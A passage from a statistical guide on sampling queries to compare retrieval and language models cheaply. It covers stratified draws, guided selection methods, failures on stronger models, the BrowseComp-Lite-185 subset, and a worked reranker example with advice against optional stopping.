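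In a stratified draw, the evaluator divides the queries into groups, called strata, and draws a fixed number at random from each. If W(g) is the weight of group g in the target, such as its share of all queries, then

estimated gap = sum over groups of W(g) × mean paired difference in g

variance = sum over groups of W(g)² × σ(g)² / n(g)

where n(g) is the number of queries drawn from the group and σ(g) the standard deviation of the paired differences within it. When the target is the full query set, each term of the variance also gets the finite population correction for its group.

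The weights matter when the groups' shares in the sample differ from their shares in the target. Suppose a benchmark has 8,000 English, 1,500 German and 500 Finnish queries, and an evaluator draws 200 of each to report on each language. Model A leads B by 0.03 in English, ties in German and trails by 0.06 in Finnish. The plain average over the 600 queries puts B ahead by 0.01. If each language is weighted by its share of the benchmark, A leads by 0.8 × 0.03 + 0.15 × 0 − 0.05 × 0.06 = 0.021.

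The equal split also reduces precision. If σ is the same in every language, those 600 queries estimate the overall gap only as well as about 300 queries drawn at random from the whole file. Drawing 480, 90 and 30, in proportion to the groups' sizes, gives the full precision of 600 random queries and makes the weights unnecessary, but 30 queries are too few to estimate the gap in Finnish precisely. When every dataset counts equally in the final score, as in BEIR, it is better to draw the same number of queries from each dataset, but more where σ is larger and all of them where the dataset is very small.

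The main benefit of stratifying is that it guarantees no group is missing from the sample. It usually makes a comparison of two models only slightly more precise, because it removes only the variance that comes from differences between groups in the models' average gap. In the earlier example of 2,000 product names and 8,000 full questions, the gap between the keyword model and embedding model A differed by 0.12 between the two kinds of query. That difference contributes 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.12² = 0.0023 to the variance. If σ is 0.25, the total variance is 0.0625, so stratifying reduces the number of queries needed by about 4%.

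The gain is larger when the groups predict the scores well. Ayyad and colleagues grouped software tasks by whether an agent had passed or failed them in earlier runs. This grouping cut the median error in the agent's estimated success rate by 31–51% compared with ordinary random draws. An updated agent tends to pass the tasks it passed before, so the grouping explains much of the variance. With 5% or 10% of the tasks, the error still reached 35% on the worst draw.

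### Choosing queries one at a time

Retrieval researchers developed guided selection mainly to save human judgments. Hosseini, Cox and colleagues (2012), in *An Uncertainty-Aware Query Selection Model for Evaluation of IR Systems*, assume that an organizer has the systems' result lists for many candidate queries but can afford to judge only some of them. In outline, their method works as follows:

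1. Start with the result lists for all candidate queries and no relevance judgments.
2. Estimate how likely each retrieved document is to be relevant. This gives every system an expected score on each query, with some uncertainty.
3. Add the query that should bring the ranking on the chosen queries closest to the ranking on all candidates, allowing for that uncertainty.
4. Have assessors judge the documents for this query.
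5. Use the new judgments to improve the relevance estimates for the remaining queries, and return to step 3 until the budget runs out.

An invented example shows why the third step depends on the queries already chosen. Three systems average 0.50, 0.40 and 0.30 on all candidate queries, and they scored 0.90, 0.50 and 0.40 on the first query chosen. One remaining query would give 0.80, 0.40 and 0.30, and another 0.10, 0.30 and 0.20. The latter is the better choice, even though it puts the best system last, because averaging it with the first query gives exactly 0.50, 0.40 and 0.30. Adding the other query would leave the best system 0.40 ahead instead of 0.10.

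Hosseini and colleagues tested the method on two TREC collections and on 1,000 queries from a commercial search engine. The queries it chose reproduced the full ranking better than those chosen by the comparison methods. The method saves assessors' time but not computation, because every system must first run on every candidate query. Kutlu, Elsayed and Lease (2018), in *Intelligent topic selection for low-cost information retrieval evaluation*, later trained a model to choose the topics. They found that when topics are chosen well, assessors' time is often better spent judging many documents for each of a few topics than a few documents for each of many topics.

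A different approach starts from the complete scores of past models and looks for queries that will predict the scores of new ones. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, do this for language-model benchmarks. Their method begins with the question whose scores are most informative about the models' overall scores, then repeatedly adds the question with the highest value of

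information about the overall scores / average information shared with the questions already chosen

Both quantities are mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A question with values of 0.30 and 0.20 has a ratio of 1.5. One with 0.24 and 0.08 has a ratio of 3.0 and is added first, because it overlaps less with the questions already chosen. A regression fitted on the past models then predicts a new model's full score from its scores on the chosen questions.

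### Do guided choices beat random draws?

When new models resemble those used to choose the items, guided methods often beat the plain average of a random sample, but much of the gain may come from the regression. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, with at most 50 items per new model. Drawing items at random and fitting a regression on past models cut the average error by 37% relative to the plain average. Choosing the best of 10,000 random subsets, also with a regression, cut it by 42%. A well-known method that clusters items by past models' results cut it by 30%.

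The regression needs many past models. Zhang and colleagues had at least 84 models per benchmark and used three quarters of them as sources. Gan, Held and Yang (2026), in *Putting HUMANS first*, had 18 audio models, used 12 to choose the items and tested on the other six. With 50 random items, the regression's predictions correlated with the full scores at 0.79, worse than the plain average's 0.86. A team with results for a dozen embedding models is closer to this second case.

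Choosing only the items on which past models differed most did even worse in Gan and colleagues' tests. The correlation was 0.72 with 50 items and never reached 0.90, even with 1,000. Their random draws gave each of the 40 tasks an equal expected share, while the items on which models differed most were probably concentrated in some of the tasks. Keeping only the search queries that best separate models carries the same risk. The best method, which combined the items' sound and text with past scores, reached a correlation of 0.95 with 67 items, while random draws needed 164.

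Machine translation is a closer parallel to retrieval because its evaluators also pay people to judge the outputs. Zouhar, Cui and Sachan (2025), in *How to Select Datapoints for Efficient Human Evaluation of NLG Models?*, used nine language pairs from a 2023 evaluation campaign to test several rules for choosing texts. One rule, which chose the texts for which the systems' translations differed most, needed 77% as much data as a random draw to reproduce the full human ranking equally well. The measure of agreement gives less weight to pairs of systems that are hard to separate statistically.

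A comparable rule in retrieval would have assessors judge the queries on which the models' top ten results differ most. Like the method of Hosseini and colleagues, this reduces judging but not computation. The 77% also comes from ranking the same systems whose outputs were used to choose the texts. When Zouhar and colleagues chose texts using four systems and ranked only the others, the diversity rule scored 92.6% on their measure and random selection scored 91.8%, a difference within the margin of error for random draws.

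Zouhar and colleagues advise against choosing the most difficult items. Doing so puts the systems used to select them at a disadvantage, as in Li's test on coding tasks, and difficult items also tend to take annotators longer. When a model predicted difficulty from the source text alone, choosing the most difficult items required 7% more data than random selection.

Another option is to choose questions by their content and ignore past results. In *Scales++* (Bean, Seedat and colleagues, 2025), a language model rates how much each question demands of 16 abilities and kinds of knowledge, and the program keeps one question from each cluster of similar ratings. On the 95 newest models in the data, 71 questions chosen this way gave an average error of 3.2 points, compared with 4.2 for a random sample. With about 140 questions the errors were nearly equal, at 2.8 and 2.7, and with about 570 both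 were 1.4. Choosing by content therefore seems most useful for very small sets, where a random draw can easily miss whole subjects.

Together, these results suggest that guided selection is unlikely to do much better than random selection. Across the 44 text benchmarks of Ling and colleagues, random subsets had an average error of 3.47 points. Two established guided methods, Anchor Points and tinyBenchmarks, had average errors of 6.52 and 3.65, and a newer one, ZipBench, had 3.23. Three of these five studies measured errors in scores rather than agreement between rankings, so the effect on rankings could be smaller or larger.

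### New and stronger models

Choosing queries based on past models can fail when a new model is better than all of them. Bowyer and colleagues tested this on seven language-model benchmarks, keeping 10% of the questions. They used 30 models to choose the questions. These models first came from the same range as the models under test, and then only from the weaker half, with the top 30% as the models under test.

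| Method | Score error, similar models | Score error, stronger models | Kendall's τ, similar models | Kendall's τ, stronger models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information-based choice with regression | 1.9 | 11.4 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| Anchor Points, weighted average | 4.9 | 11.7 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Random draw, plain average | 3.5 | 3.8 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Random draw with correction | 3.0 | 3.6 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

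The errors are root mean squares in percentage points. The information-based method goes from the best result in the table to the worst ranking, while the random draw barely changes. Part of the failure comes from the regression, which was fitted only to scores lower than those it must predict. But Anchor Points, which uses no regression, also ranks the stronger models less accurately than a random draw does. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that few methods, if any, consistently beat a random sample's plain average on stronger models.

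The correction in the last row comes from Zhang and colleagues, who call it augmented inverse propensity weighting. It keeps the random draw and uses older models only to adjust the average:

estimate = mean on kept items + (1 − n/N) × (mean prediction on dropped items − mean prediction on kept items)

A regression fitted on the kept items predicts the new model's scores from the older models' scores. If the kept items look easier than the dropped ones, the correction lowers the estimate. Poor predictions make the correction less useful but introduce little bias, because the kept items are still a random sample. If the predictions correlate with the true scores at 0.5, the standard error falls by about 13%. For a ranking, the regression would have to predict paired differences between models, which is probably harder.

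These experiments used language models rather than search models, but the closest evidence on embeddings is similar. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) chose whole benchmarks from MTEB and used the results to predict models' scores on benchmarks that were not candidates for selection. The predictions were no better than those from randomly chosen benchmarks. Descriptions of the data can sometimes help when choosing whole datasets. *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (2026) found that choosing datasets to be as different as possible preserved rankings better than random choice for time-series classification, but helped little for recommender systems.

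A guided subset is therefore best suited to repeated checks on versions of the same model. A random draw is safer for comparing a new type of retriever with older ones.

### Shuffled once, cut at 185

BrowseComp-Lite-185 shows how a properly random draw can still lead to overconfidence. BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 hard questions for agents that search the web, and a full run is expensive. In *Traverse*, Ma, Aster and colleagues (2026) shuffled the questions once and kept the first K. To choose K, they took nine earlier runs, five with one attempt per question and four with five attempts, and compared each run's accuracy on the first K questions with its accuracy on all 1,266. They looked for the smallest K that kept the difference within a given tolerance for every run.

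| Largest deviation allowed | Questions needed, one attempt | Questions needed, five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 345 | 785 |
| 2 points | 230 | 695 |
| 3 points | 185 | 650 |
| 4 points | – | 190 |
| 5 points | – | 185 |

They settled on 185, which kept the single-attempt runs within 3 points of their full scores. Sampling theory predicts larger errors for new models. At 50% accuracy, the standard deviation of a right-or-wrong score is 0.5, so the standard error is

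0.5/√185 × √(1 − 185/1,266) = 0.034

or 3.4 points. A random subset of this size is within 3 points of the full score only about 62% of the time, and the 95% margin is 6.7 points. Staying within 3 points in 95% of draws would take about 580 questions. At 73% accuracy, roughly what Ma and colleagues' own agent scores on the full benchmark, the standard error is still 3.0 points.

The tolerance describes only the runs used to choose the subset size. As questions are added, a run's accuracy on the subset drifts above and below its full score, so searching for the smallest acceptable K selects a size at which the available runs happen to be close to their full scores. The runs also all used the same shuffle, so five runs are much weaker evidence than five independent draws. A new agent that succeeds on the same questions as the old ones may also score close to its full accuracy on the subset,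 but a different kind of agent could easily be 5 points off.

The runs with five attempts show signs of this problem. At slightly fewer than 650 questions, at least one of them was still more than 3 points from its full score. The standard error at that size is at most 1.4 points, so a single run would be that far off in only about 3% of shuffles. This shuffle seems to have been unlucky for at least one run.

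The 185 questions are still useful for comparing versions of the same agent, as Ma and colleagues did, because the difficulty of the questions affects every version and cancels in the comparison. Averaged over three attempts, their agent scored 65.2 on the subset with the final training method, 60.4 before reinforcement learning and 51.7 with a different reinforcement learning method. If σ is 0.35, the standard error of a gap is 2.4 points, so the lead of 13.5 points is convincing and the lead of 4.8 is borderline.

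A team can choose K using some of its past runs, then check whether it meets the tolerance on others, ideally from different kinds of models. It can also repeat the calculation over thousands of shuffles of the stored results and choose the K that meets the tolerance in 95% of them.

### A worked case

Suppose a team wants to rank three rerankers on a benchmark of 6,000 queries. Each query takes 10 seconds per reranker, so the full comparison would take 50 GPU hours.

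1. Name the target. The team wants the order on all 6,000 queries by mean nDCG@10, so the finite population correction applies.
2. Name the smallest gap that matters. The team would not change rerankers for less than 0.02.
3. Shuffle the identifiers with a recorded seed and run the first 200 as a pilot. The largest σ among the three pairs is 0.22. An estimate from 200 queries is typically off by 5–10%, so the team plans with 0.24. It does not look at which reranker is ahead.
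4. Compute n. With three comparisons, a Bonferroni threshold of 0.0167 and 80% power, the sample-size formula gives 1,511 queries, and the finite population correction lowers this to 1,207. The team rounds up to 1,210.
5. Run the first 1,210 queries of the shuffled list, which include the pilot. If a reranker times out on a query, run it again. Dropping it would remove mostly long or difficult queries.
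6. Publish the 1,210 identifiers, the seed and code, the reason for choosing 1,210, and every reranker's score on each query. Readers can then calculate σ for any pair and add their own models.
7. Report an interval for each paired difference.

| Pair | Mean difference | σ | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A minus B | 0.029 | 0.22 | 0.015 to 0.043 |
| A minus C | 0.035 | 0.24 | 0.020 to 0.050 |
| B minus C | 0.006 | 0.19 | −0.006 to 0.018 |

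Each interval has 98.3% coverage, so that all three contain the true differences at least 95% of the time. A is the best reranker on this benchmark. The order of B and C is uncertain, but the whole interval for their difference lies within 0.02 of zero, so the team can treat them as equal and stop after 10 GPU hours.

If it needs to publish a complete ranking, it should run B and C on the remaining 4,790 queries, which takes another 27 hours. The full run determines their order on the benchmark exactly, but as an estimate for future searches of the same kind, the gap between them still has a standard error of about 0.0025.

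The team should not keep adding 100 queries at a time until the difference between B and C becomes significant, because each extra test is another chance of a false positive. If two models are equally good on the wider population and a team tests at the 5% level after 100, 200 and so on up to 1,000 queries, the probability of at least one significant result is about 19%. With 50 such tests it is about 32%, and with no limit on the number of queries a significant result will eventually appear.

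Stopping early also exaggerates the gap. With σ = 0.25 and 100 queries, a difference must be at least 0.049 to be significant. If the true gap is 0.01 and the team stops when the measured gap reaches that threshold, it will report a lead about five times too large, or the wrong winner if chance favored the weaker model.

Adding queries between tests is fine if the team plans the tests in advance and makes each one stricter. For five equally spaced tests, a significance threshold of about 0.016 for each keeps the overall risk of a false positive at 5%. Retesting a close pair of models on the full query set needs no adjustment if the goal is to rank them on that set, because the final result then has no sampling error. If the goal is to rank them for future searches, testing at the 5% level at 1,210 queries and again at 6,000 raises the risk for that pair to about 9%.
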